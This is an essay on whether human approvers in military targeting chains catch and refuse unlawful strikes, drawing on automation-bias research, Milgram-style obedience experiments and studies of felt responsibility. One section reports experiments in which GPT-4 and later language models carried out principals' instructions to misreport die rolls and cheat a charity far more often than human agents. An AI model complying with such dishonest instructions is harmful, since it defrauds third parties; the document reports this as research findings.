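People may be more willing to doubt a machine's morals than its facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority. None described following the robot blindly, although people who defer may not notice or admit it. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the system "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. An approver who doubts a machine's advice but relies on the information it provides could still approve an unlawful strike, because the lawfulness of a strike often depends on facts such as who is inside a building.

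*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports 2023 experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. A second approver who has learned from the same software as the first may therefore be a poor check on the first.

### When people reject a machine that is right

Approvers can also make the opposite mistake, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had shown the aircraft climbing and, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. But the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement.

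In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to failures in the missile's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An order to trust the machine more might have helped on the *Vincennes* but made the Patriot accidents more likely, so approvers need a way to tell when a particular recommendation is wrong.

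More accurate software can make it harder for the approver to recognise an unlawful strike. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The total number of mistakes may still fall. Suppose one system makes one error in 100 recommendations and its approver catches 20 per cent of errors, while another makes ten and its approver catches 60 per cent. On average, 0.8 errors get past the first approver and four get past the second. The first arrangement is safer, but its approver contributes less to that safety.

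### Whether accountability makes approvers more careful

Accountability can reduce automation bias, at least in the laboratory. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An army that judges its approvers mainly on speed should not expect the same benefit.

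An earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had less clear results. Telling pilots they would have to justify their performance made no reliable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Accountability also depends on the approver having something to check and enough time to check it. The threat of prosecution cannot help them complete a ten-minute check in 144 seconds, and it might encourage them to reject sound advice.

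The design of the approval step may help more. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, also cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the most effective designs push people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An approval system could, for example, show the original images and record the approver's own judgement before it reveals the software's recommendation. Each approval would then take longer, so a force would have to hire more approvers or strike fewer targets.

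### Lavender and the errors that commanders accept

Even a careful approver will let mistakes through if the rules allow them. This possibility is central to the dispute over Lavender, a decision-support system that Israeli forces used in Gaza to search databases for suspected militants.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) write in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that operators reportedly treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, relied on *+972*'s reporting to argue that the people in the loop were "simply laundering algorithmic decisions".

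The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting gave another explanation for the errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin in the *Washington Post* and concludes that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. On this account, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required.

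These explanations call for different remedies. If approvers had only 20 seconds, more time might have helped them catch mistakes. If commanders set a low threshold, an approver could spend an hour on a file, correctly find that it met the standard, and still approve a strike on a civilian. Suppose commanders accept any identification that the software rates at least 80 per cent likely to be correct. Even if these ratings are accurate, one in five of the identifications rated at exactly 80 per cent will be wrong, and the files may not show which.

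Both problems could have occurred together, since a low threshold produces more targets and leaves less time to review each one. More time and better evidence would help an approver find individual mistakes. But if the threshold itself is reckless, the approver would have to challenge the commander who set it.

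## Laboratory evidence on whether people in a hierarchy refuse to cause harm

An approver who recognises that a strike is unlawful still has to refuse it. Psychologists have studied this kind of refusal (f in the earlier formula) since the early 1960s, mostly by having an authority tell a volunteer to hurt a stranger. Most of these experiments put the volunteer at the end of the chain of command, like the soldier who fires. A few put the volunteer in the middle, like an approver, and those volunteers usually refused less often.

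### Milgram's procedure and first result

Most of this research follows a procedure Milgram described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around Yale University, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what he called a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

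The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and pressed a switch on a shock generator after each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The generator was fake, but every teacher had first felt a real 45-volt shock from a hidden battery. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and from then on he gave no answers. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth reply, the experiment ended.

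Of the 40 men, 26 (65 per cent) went all the way to 450 volts. Yale psychology students who had read a description of the procedure expected about 1 per cent to do so. Many of the men clearly had doubts, since they sweated, trembled or stuttered as they carried on, but most never refused to continue.

The 14 men who refused had all given shocks of at least 300 volts first. The experimenter demanded 1,094 shocks from the 40 men in total, and they refused 14, or about 1.3 per cent. After the learner first pounded on the wall, they refused 14 of 294, just under 5 per cent. An approver who clears one request after another may likewise be unlikely to refuse any particular one, even if they would probably refuse eventually. In the laboratory a single refusal ended the harm, but a commander whose approver refuses can sometimes find another approver.

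### What made people refuse more or less often

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them after checking the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Of the 740 participants in these versions, 323 (44 per cent) went to 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between versions. In the version researchers usually take as the baseline, the teacher could hear the learner's cries through the wall.

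| Version | Went to 450 volts | Refused at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learner heard from the next room | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 77.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse first | 4 of 40 | 90% |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 | 80% |
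| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 7.5% |

In Milgram's experiments, people refused more often the closer they were to the person they thought they were hurting. An approver who sees a map reference and a casualty estimate is further from the victim than any of Milgram's participants, who had all met the person they were told to shock. Live video might reduce that distance a little, but no participant watched the victim on a screen.

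The experimenter's absence had a larger effect than the learner's presence. When the experimenter left the room and could only be reached by telephone, more than three-quarters of the teachers stopped before the end. When the experimenter left recorded instructions instead, 25 of 40 stopped. An approver whose commander is in another building might therefore find it easier to refuse.

Two rebellious colleagues helped even more. When two fellow teachers instead urged the participant to carry on, 29 of 40 participants went to the end, only four more than in the baseline. This is mildly reassuring about chains in which earlier approvers have said yes. The rebels' effect suggests that an approver should be able to see colleagues' objections. In many chains a refusal sends the request back, so someone who receives a revised version may never learn that a colleague refused the first one.

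In the version with two experimenters, one told the teacher to stop and the other said to continue, and only 4 of 20 teachers gave the highest shock. This resembles a disagreement between a commander and a military lawyer. A lawyer who objects where the approver can hear may therefore make a refusal more likely, even if the commander is free to ignore the advice.

Teachers who could choose the shock level hardly ever chose the maximum, so a hidden wish to hurt people is unlikely to explain the other results. An approver with real discretion may behave quite differently from one asked only to confirm a commander's choice.

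Haslam and colleagues also estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. They found that having someone else press the switch multiplied the odds of going to the end by about nine, while having peers who rebelled divided them by about twelve. But each estimate depends on one version with 40 participants, and Milgram designed the versions one by one rather than as a systematic set, so the order of the results is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

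### People who pass the order on

In the version with the fewest refusals, the participant read out the word pairs while another teacher, who worked for Milgram, gave the shocks. Three of the 40 participants refused. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate is wide, from about 3 to 20 per cent, compared with 24 to 53 per cent in the baseline.

This result is a bad sign for approval steps, because most people in a targeting chain also do a supporting task and leave the killing to someone else. Unlike an approver, though, the word-reader was never asked for permission. A participant who objected had to interfere with what another person was doing, rather than just withhold approval.

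An experiment by Kilham and Mann (1974) with Australian students came closer to an approver's position. Some participants were "transmitters", who passed on the order to give a shock, and others were "executants", who pressed the switch. About 54 per cent of the transmitters went to the maximum, compared with 28 per cent of the executants. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, notes that 28 per cent was the lowest rate of obedience anyone had reported for a standard version. These students were unusually ready to refuse, but much less so when they only had to relay the order. Men obeyed more than women in this experiment, but Blass found no such difference in nine other comparisons.

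People who supervise someone else's cruelty may refuse even less often than those who carry it out. Blass describes an unpublished 1982 experiment by Shelton, who had participants read a detailed account of Milgram's work and answer questions about it. She then asked them to act as the experimenter and oversee a teacher. They knew that the learner was acting, but not that the teacher was too. As the shocks rose, the teacher became angry and tearful, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop. Of the 24 participants, 22 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts. They apparently did not recognise themselves in what they had read. Teaching an army's approvers about Milgram may therefore not make them refuse.

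A more recent study, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), used real, mildly painful shocks. Participants relayed an experimenter's order to another person, who then shocked a fellow volunteer or held back. The participants could pass on the opposite of what they heard. Of 48 intermediaries, 13 said they had disobeyed orders to shock, and 10 of those said they did it to spare the victim. That is a higher refusal rate than among Milgram's word-readers, perhaps because a participant could disobey by pressing a different button, without a confrontation. Disobedience also caused harm at least once, when one participant in a related experiment kept sending shocks after instructions not to. The researchers also measured brain activity and the sense of agency, which bear on what intermediaries feel rather than on what they do.

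### Harm through paperwork, and who answers for it

Approvers usually do harm by completing a form, which people seem to find easier than pressing a switch. In *Administrative Obedience*, Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986) told participants to unsettle a job applicant while he took a test, supposedly as part of a research project. If he failed, he would stay unemployed. The applicant was an actor, but the participants believed that they had made him fail and lose the job. More than 90 per cent carried out the orders, although they considered them unfair and did not enjoy the task. When the experimenter left or two colleagues rebelled, obedience fell by about as much as in Milgram's versions.

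Losing a job is much less serious than being shot or electrocuted, so the milder harm may account for some of the extra obedience. The participants also saw the applicant fail, so they could not tell themselves he would be fine. They obeyed even though they disapproved of what they were doing.

In later work, Meeus and Raaijmakers told some participants that they would be legally liable for harm to the applicant, and obedience dropped steeply. This is some of the best evidence for the view that people who expect to be held responsible for a decision will resist a bad order. It also fits the finding by Skitka and colleagues that accountability reduced the errors people made with automated aids. But these participants risked nothing by refusing, whereas an approver may be punished for approving or for refusing. If courts rarely convict approvers but commanders often remove uncooperative ones,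 fear of liability could be the weaker pressure.

Tilker (1970) had participants watch a teacher shock a learner in a procedure like Milgram's, without giving shocks themselves. Tilker varied how responsible each observer was for the learner's safety and how much of the learner's suffering the observer could see or hear. Observers were most likely to step in when they had full responsibility and the most exposure to the suffering. An armed force that names one approver as responsible but shows that person only a summary provides the responsibility without the exposure.

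### Instruments or believers

Milgram explained his results by proposing that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. As Blass recounts it, a person in this state feels responsible to the authority but not for what the authority tells them to do. An approver in this state would take care to process the file correctly and on time, but leave the decision whether to kill to the commander.

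The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject this picture. In their account, "engaged followership", people carry on because they believe in the cause that the authority represents. Milgram's teachers wanted to help science, and those who stopped had come to care more about the learner. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* summarises the theory as a contest between identifying with the experimenter and identifying with the learner. *Shock Treatment* supports the theory with later research on Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Milgram drew on Hannah Arendt's portrait of Eichmann as an unthinking bureaucrat, but the later research found that he knew exactly what he was doing, believed in it and showed initiative.

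Both accounts have evidence against them. Two findings fit poorly with the agentic account, which holds that obedient participants felt like instruments of the experimenter. When Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide up the responsibility, those who had obeyed completely gave the experimenter only slightly more of it than they gave themselves. The experimenter's first three replies to reluctant participants, which were closer to requests than commands, often worked, but participants who heard the fourth, a direct order, refused.

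Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram against both points, arguing that people who divide up responsibility afterwards may be blaming themselves in a way they did not at the time, and that the fourth reply contradicted a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. They also attack the evidence for engaged followership. Social psychologists expected participants in one version of the experiment to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet that version produced one of the highest rates of obedience. In other recent work, people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the task as a commercial marketing test, which few people would consider a noble cause.

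The two theories lead to different advice about approvers. If the agentic account is right, f should rise when an approver has explicit personal responsibility and works outside the commander's direct authority. If people act as engaged followers, a committed approver may accept full responsibility for an unlawful strike because they think it serves the war. Making that person more accountable would do little, and it would matter more to choose approvers who see protecting civilians and obeying the law as part of the mission. Engaged followership also implies that a commander who explains why a strike is essential will get more unlawful approvals than one who relies on rank alone.

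A third explanation, which Grzyb and Dolinski also discuss, is that people dread the confrontation. To stop, participants had to tell a stern man to his face that he was doing something wrong. In the versions of Milgram's experiment where they could stop without a confrontation, an average of about 11 per cent went to the end, compared with about 55 per cent in the others. This explanation doesn't assume any special mental state, and it suggests a simple improvement. Approvers could refuse without a confrontation if "not approved" were an ordinary answer on a form sent to someone other than the commander who wants the strike. These explanations can all be partly true, since an approver may believe in the war, defer to the commander and also hate arguments.

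### Doubts about the experiments

Haslam and colleagues report that many of Milgram's participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that Milgram's own notes describe some versions of the experiment as hard to take seriously. If many participants pressed the last switch because they had guessed that the shocks were fake, the refusal rate among those who believed in the harm was higher than the table suggests. As evidence that his first group of 40 believed the shocks were real, Milgram reported that when he asked them to rate the pain of the last shocks on a 14-point scale, their average answer was 13.4.

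Recordings also show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four scripted replies. The results therefore partly measure how people respond to someone who keeps finding new arguments. This is a flaw in the experiment, but it makes the situation more like that of an approver whose commander keeps pressing after a refusal.

The psychologist Don Mixon, whose objection Blass discusses, argued that Milgram's participants had reason to believe the learner would not be seriously harmed. The experimenter had said that the shocks were painful but caused no permanent damage, and people reasonably expect a university not to let anyone die in its laboratory. Mixon read descriptions of the procedure to people and asked how many participants would obey to the end. They predicted that nobody would when the description made the danger to the learner clear, and that 90 per cent would when it played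 down the danger. If Mixon is right, many of Milgram's participants trusted an institution and suppressed their doubts, rather than knowingly hurting a man. The psychologist V. Lee Hamilton replied that they still pressed the switches. She thought they were more like employees who make an unsafe product, assuming that the company would never really endanger its customers, than like soldiers ordered to shoot civilians.

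That comparison makes the experiments less relevant to an approver who is ordered to shoot prisoners, where no reassurance is available, and more relevant to a reckless strike, where the approver has a doubt and a colleague answers that intelligence staff have already checked. In the reckless strike, f is hard to separate from d, because the approver can avoid refusing by deciding that nothing is wrong after all.

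Modern researchers cannot repeat Milgram's full procedure for ethical reasons, so they stop at 150 volts, as the American psychologist Jerry Burger did in 2009. Miller reports in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that Burger found obedience comparable to Milgram's, but that seeing another person refuse did not significantly reduce it. Milgram had used two rebels and let the experiment run to its end, so the results do not contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to rely on a single dissenting colleague.

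Grzyb and Dolinski ran a similar version in Poland with 80 participants. They told people at least three times that they could leave and keep their money, and none said afterwards that they had doubted the shocks. Among those who only tested the learner, 36 of 40 reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 among those who had first spent about eight minutes teaching him. That difference could easily be chance, but acquaintance with the learner did make people hesitate, and the experimenter had to press the second group to continue significantly more often.

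Milgram's first 14 refusals all came after 150 volts, so these experiments, which stopped there, can't show how many people would have gone to the end. They do make it unlikely that the original findings were specific to their time. Blass found no upward or downward trend in obedience across experiments published between 1963 and 1985, although the rates ranged from 28 to 91 per cent. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method that avoids doubts about whether participants believe the shocks are real. They give real shocks and hear no cover story, but the shocks have to be mild.

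### Whether a person refuses where a machine would not

None of these experiments compares a human intermediary with software that carries out the same instruction, which is the alternative armed forces are now considering. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, where the harm was financial and the sums were small.

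In their main experiment, 390 people acted as "principals". Each wrote instructions telling an agent how to report ten die rolls, and would earn between 1 and 6 cents per roll depending on the number reported. Another 975 people acted as agents. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, so they lost money by being honest when the principal wanted a lie. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In a second experiment, the agents reported a principal's income for a 35 per cent "tax" that went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

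People and machines both nearly always complied when principals wanted honest reports, but people were less likely than machines to comply fully when principals wanted to cheat as much as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 42 per cent of human agents complied fully in the die-roll task, compared with 93 per cent of machine agents. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent.

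This is direct evidence for the friction claim, at least where money is concerned. Many of the human agents reported honestly even though they gained nothing from refusing. But refusing was unusually easy for them, because they worked alone and online, would never meet the principal, and only had to type the true number. Milgram's participants also refused far more often when the experimenter was out of the room. An approver who sits beside a commander is likely to refuse less often than these agents did.

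A machine's rate of refusal can change faster than a person's. Köbis and colleagues tested three other models from 2024 and found that they also mostly complied unless the researchers added a warning. General reminders about honesty had little effect on the newer models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the principal's instructions, worked best. A developer could in principle build a machine that refuses a class of unlawful requests more reliably than a person does, but someone would have to define that class in advance, and the person giving the orders might be able to remove the ban.

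The experiments also bear on m, the effect of an arrangement on what people propose. When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they could set a machine's goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The dial let them ask for cheating without saying so. A commander who asks a targeting team for more results, and never mentions the rules, may be asking for violations in much the same way. In a further study, principals who could choose their agents preferred dishonest ones, both human and machine. A commander who can pick the approver may pick someone who never refuses, in which case the average person's readiness to refuse could not be used to estimate f.

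### What the results imply for f

Across Milgram's versions, the refusal rate ran from 7.5 to 97.5 per cent among people recruited in the same way, so f depends heavily on the arrangement. With the invented values used earlier for the other probabilities (s = 0.8, d = 0.3 and h = 0.8), an approval step would stop between about 1 and 19 per cent of unlawful strikes. Neither figure is an estimate for an army, but the range shows how much an army could gain or lose depending on where it puts the approver.

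A typical approver works under several of the conditions that went with fewer refusals. They are far from the victim, they leave the killing to someone else, and the commander who wants the strike is often in the room or on the line. However, the approver's consent is formally required, unlike that of Milgram's word-readers. A force could add other things that helped in the laboratory, such as explicit responsibility, a lawyer who objects aloud and a way to refuse without a confrontation.

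It is harder to say whether soldiers would refuse more or less often than these volunteers. Milgram's participants were mostly working adults, and Kilham and Mann's were students. All of them could walk out, and none had sworn to obey anyone. A soldier has spent months learning to follow orders promptly, depends on the people giving them and can lose a career by refusing. Military training alone does not seem to produce refusals, since the sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets would have fired at unidentified people. Officers may also underestimate how many people obey. According to Blass, when researchers showed Canadian officer candidates Milgram's procedure but not its result, about 24 per cent of them predicted that other Canadians would obey completely.

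Other differences could make soldiers more likely to refuse. They learn in advance, from the law of war, that some orders are crimes, whereas Milgram's participants had only minutes to work out for themselves that an experimenter at a respected university was asking them to do something wrong. Experienced soldiers also know what a bomb does, so they can't be reassured, as Milgram's participants were, that they are causing no permanent damage.

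The experiments may differ most from military practice in how unusual the harmful request was. Milgram's participants were asked to give a stranger electric shocks, a bizarre request that made them sweat. A targeting officer approves lawful killings as part of the job, and an unlawful request arrives in the same format as the rest. No laboratory study has measured how often people refuse to approve the one wrongful killing in a long series of legitimate ones.

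## Whether people who order, relay or carry out harm feel responsible for it

The diffusion claim depends on people in a chain of command feeling less responsible, but obedience experiments mostly measure how many people refuse and reveal little about how responsible people feel while they obey. The psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have spent about a decade trying to measure that feeling in people who give orders, pass them on and carry them out.

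Their work also addresses a question that Milgram's idea of an agentic state left open. If people under orders feel less responsible, the commander might feel more responsible, or nobody might.

### Measuring the feeling

People asked how responsible they felt may give the answer that makes them look good, so Caspar's group also uses an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. When people press a key on purpose and hear a tone a moment later, they judge the gap to be shorter than when something else makes them move, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Psychologists call this intentional binding. Researchers interpret a longer estimate of the same gap as a weaker sense of agency.

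In the basic experiment, two strangers act as "agent" and "victim", and later swap roles. The researchers attach electrodes to the victim's hand and set the shocks at a level the victim finds mildly painful. Both people have felt the shocks and know they are real. The agent then presses one of two keys, 60 times in each condition. One key shocks the victim and earns the agent five euro cents, and the other does neither. In one condition the agent chooses freely, and in the other someone tells the agent which key to press. A tone follows each press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimates the delay.

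### What commanders say and what their timing suggests

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a third volunteer, the "commander". They recruited 36 women in groups of three, and each woman took every role. In the condition with orders, the commander stood beside the agent and told her aloud whether to give a shock. The commander and the agent both earned money for each shock.

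Afterwards the women rated how responsible they had felt. The average was 89 per cent when they acted as free agents, 81.5 per cent when they gave orders and 41 per cent when they followed them. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

The timing test matched the ratings for people under orders but not for commanders. Agents' average estimate of the delay rose from 437 milliseconds when they chose freely to 487 when they obeyed. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched the agent choose. By this measure, deciding what happened to the victim gave commanders no more sense of agency than watching did.

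Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they ought to. But binding may also depend partly on movement, and the commanders had not moved. In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commander pressed a key that displayed her order on the agent's screen. Her binding was no stronger when the agent had to obey than when the agent could ignore her. But the gap she judged now included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable, so the researchers could not compare her estimates with the agent's.

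The number of shocks barely supports the diffusion claim. In the first experiment, the women chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents (31.6 versus 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3 versus 36.3). After seeing the results, the researchers said they think this happened because victims in the second experiment could not tell who had made the decision, which let agents hide behind the commander's instruction. If this is right, a clear record of who decided may restrain people more than a short chain of command does.

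### What happens when the subordinate may refuse

In one condition of the second experiment, the agent could follow or ignore the commander's instruction, which resembles an approval step. In another, a computer randomly scrambled the commander's choice before the agent saw it, and the agent had to obey whatever appeared.

| Arrangement | Commander's rated responsibility | Agent's rated responsibility |
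|---|---|---|
| Agent must obey | 90% | 37% |
| Agent may refuse | 42% | 83% |
| Computer scrambles the order, agent must obey | 64% | 36% |

When the agent gained the right to refuse, responsibility seems to have moved from the commander to her rather than disappearing. Their two ratings added up to 127 when the agent had to obey and 125 when she could refuse. These sums are a crude measure, since the women were not dividing a fixed amount. With the scrambled orders, the sum fell to 100, because commanders felt less responsible and agents felt no more responsible.

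A commander who sends a strike to an approver with a real veto might feel less responsible in the same way. This does no harm if the approver takes the decision as seriously as these agents did. The danger arises when the commander thinks the approver is deciding and the approver thinks the commander has already decided. If they felt as responsible as the women in comparable positions in the experiment, their ratings would be 42 and 37 per cent, but the experiment did not test that combination.

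The commanders' low rating of their own responsibility may also have been accurate rather than an excuse. Agents ignored about a third of the instructions when they were free to do so, and only they earned money in that condition.

### Intermediaries, and robots as subordinates

Caspar's 2022 study of intermediaries measured how they felt as well as whether they disobeyed. Participants in turn ordered shocks freely through a human assistant, ordered them freely through a robot, and relayed the experimenter's orders to the human assistant. The robot only pressed the button it was told to press, so it was more like a remotely fired missile than a weapon that picks its own targets.

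Caspar and colleagues ran the study with one group in a brain scanner and another wearing electrodes on the scalp (EEG).

| Role | Rated responsibility, scanner group | Rated responsibility, EEG group |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% |
| Commander of a human | 81% | 76% |
| Intermediary | 56% | 56% |

Intermediaries felt less responsible than commanders, as the diffusion claim predicts. But they still felt some responsibility, and their ratings were higher than those of the women who gave shocks under orders in 2018. Binding did not differ between the three roles, though the researchers measured it only in the EEG group.

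In the scans, brain regions that respond to other people's pain became more active when the victim's hand twitched, by a similar amount in all three roles. To find out whether that amount was low, Caspar and colleagues compared these scans with those from an earlier experiment, in which other people had pressed the shock key themselves. Some regions linked to empathy and social perception had been more active in those people. The researchers also looked for a pattern of activity across the whole brain that earlier work had tied to seeing others in pain. On that measure, only intermediaries responded clearly less than people who had freely given the shocks themselves. The evidence that relaying an order dulls empathy is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that giving one does.

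Surprisingly, an EEG wave that peaks about four-tenths of a second after the shock responded more strongly to the victim's pain when a robot had carried out the order than when a human had. Caspar and colleagues attribute this to a commander being able to share responsibility with a human assistant but not with a simple machine. The result supports the diffusion claim fairly directly, because the commander made the same decision in both cases and only the subordinate changed. It also suggests that putting a person between a commander and the victim could make the commander respond less to the harm.

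Despite that stronger response, participants ordered almost the same number of shocks through the robot as through the human, averaging 22.6 and 22.5 out of 60. Two later brain waves were larger in participants who ordered fewer shocks, but neither clearly differed between robot and human. The difference in rated responsibility between robot and human also appeared only in the EEG group.

All these brain results come from small samples. The researchers could use scans from 23 of 40 participants, EEG recordings from 30 of 48, and timing estimates from 28 of those 48. By their own calculation, 23 people were enough to reliably detect only a very large difference between roles. They dropped 12 people from the scanner analysis and 11 from the EEG analysis because those participants had given too few shocks to provide usable data. The brain results therefore leave out the most reluctant participants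 and describe people who were fairly willing to cause pain.

### Whether officer training restores felt responsibility

Military life could weaken soldiers' sense of agency, because they spend years following orders, or strengthen it in those who learn to answer for their decisions. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) looked for both effects in Belgium.

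They first compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. The students' binding was weaker when they acted under orders than when they chose freely, while the cadets' was weak in both cases. It made no difference whether a captain in uniform or a scientist in civilian clothes gave the orders. Apparently, even this early in their training, the cadets had come to experience a free choice much as they experienced an order.

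The researchers then tested 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant. When they could choose freely, the senior cadets showed stronger binding than the privates. They also showed stronger binding than the first-year cadets, but this difference was less certain and could be due to chance. Under orders, the three groups did not reliably differ.

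The last result matters most for approval steps. Whatever officers learn may help an approver with real discretion, but the study found no such benefit in binding when officers followed orders. Even under orders, however, the senior cadets' brains responded more strongly to the tone that followed each key press, which the researchers interpret as stronger processing of the outcome of their actions. The tone sounded whether or not the victim received a shock, so this response need not reflect concern for the victim.

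Caspar and colleagues call their conclusion about training tentative because they compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through their careers. The groups also differed in education, since the senior cadets had master's degrees and privates need only an elementary school certificate. One obvious alternative explanation, that people with a weak sense of agency drop out before they become officers, did not fit the data, because first-year cadets who stayed in the army had weaker binding (the study's measure of agency) than those who left. The research centre's announcement, CRCN's *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency*, has a more confident title than the design can support.

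Later work found smaller differences between soldiers and civilians. Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, scanned people who acted as agents or commanders, either freely or under orders. Binding weakened under orders in both roles, and they found no reliable difference between officer cadets and civilians in the brain activity that went with it. The study included only 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Its result for commanders also fits poorly with the 2022 study. A commander acting under orders is in effect an intermediary, and in 2022 intermediaries showed the same binding as free commanders.

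*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) studied refusal to obey orders to hurt someone. It compared 53 officer cadets in their third or fourth year with 56 civilians. In each of two sessions, the experimenter gave 80 orders to shock a victim and 40 orders not to. Nobody had refused in pilot tests, so the experimenter explicitly told participants that they did not have to follow the instructions. The victim was an actor, and the researchers had secretly turned the shocks down until they no longer hurt.

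Every cadet refused at least once, but cadets refused less than civilians did. In the two sessions, 62 and 66 per cent of cadets refused at least a tenth of the time, compared with 75 and 71 per cent of civilians. Six cadets refused more than nine orders in ten. The cadets' discipline also protected the victim, since none of them gave many shocks against orders, whereas five civilians did. Money may partly explain why cadets refused less. Civilians kept what they earned from shocks, but army rules forbade this for cadets, so their earnings went to charity, which may have made a shock easier to justify.

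These cadets had less of a sense of agency when they refused than when they obeyed, as measured by binding, although a second statistical method left this result in doubt. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that refusing is a harder decision for people trained to obey, and that they do not feel the decision is fully theirs. If so, officer training may teach people to take responsibility for the decisions their job involves without making it feel natural to refuse an order.

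### Whether binding measures responsibility

There are good reasons to doubt that a shorter estimate of a delay reflects something morally important, as much of this argument assumes. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that people can show this effect, called binding, when they merely watch actions in a virtual environment, so it doesn't require an intention to act. Some experiments have found that binding rises and falls with the agency people report, and others have found no connection. The paper points out that the two can differ, since someone wobbling along on an unfamiliar bicycle knows who is causing the movement but feels little control over it.

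Orders also weaken binding when the key press hurts no one. In the 2018 experiments, agents who obeyed an order to spare the victim showed the same kind of change as those who obeyed an order to shock. Binding may therefore reflect whether people chose an action, but it is a poor guide to whether they feel responsible for the harm.

The effect has replicated unevenly, even within Caspar's group. It appeared in both 2018 experiments and among the civilian students in 2020. In 2021, Caspar and colleagues found no effect on average among 25 people in a brain scanner. Another 25 outside the scanner showed a small effect, which passed the usual statistical threshold only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. But ratings of responsibility fell by more than 60 per cent in both groups when people acted under orders. The researchers think the effect was weaker in the scanner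 because the experimenter was in another room, much as Milgram's participants obeyed less when orders came by telephone, but that would not explain why the ratings fell so far.

The same study offers some evidence that the two measures are related. Among people in the scanner, those whose rated responsibility fell most under orders also tended to show the greatest weakening of binding. The correlation was 0.38, so differences in one measure account for about 14 per cent of the differences in the other. Binding alone is therefore not a reliable measure of whether an approver feels responsible.

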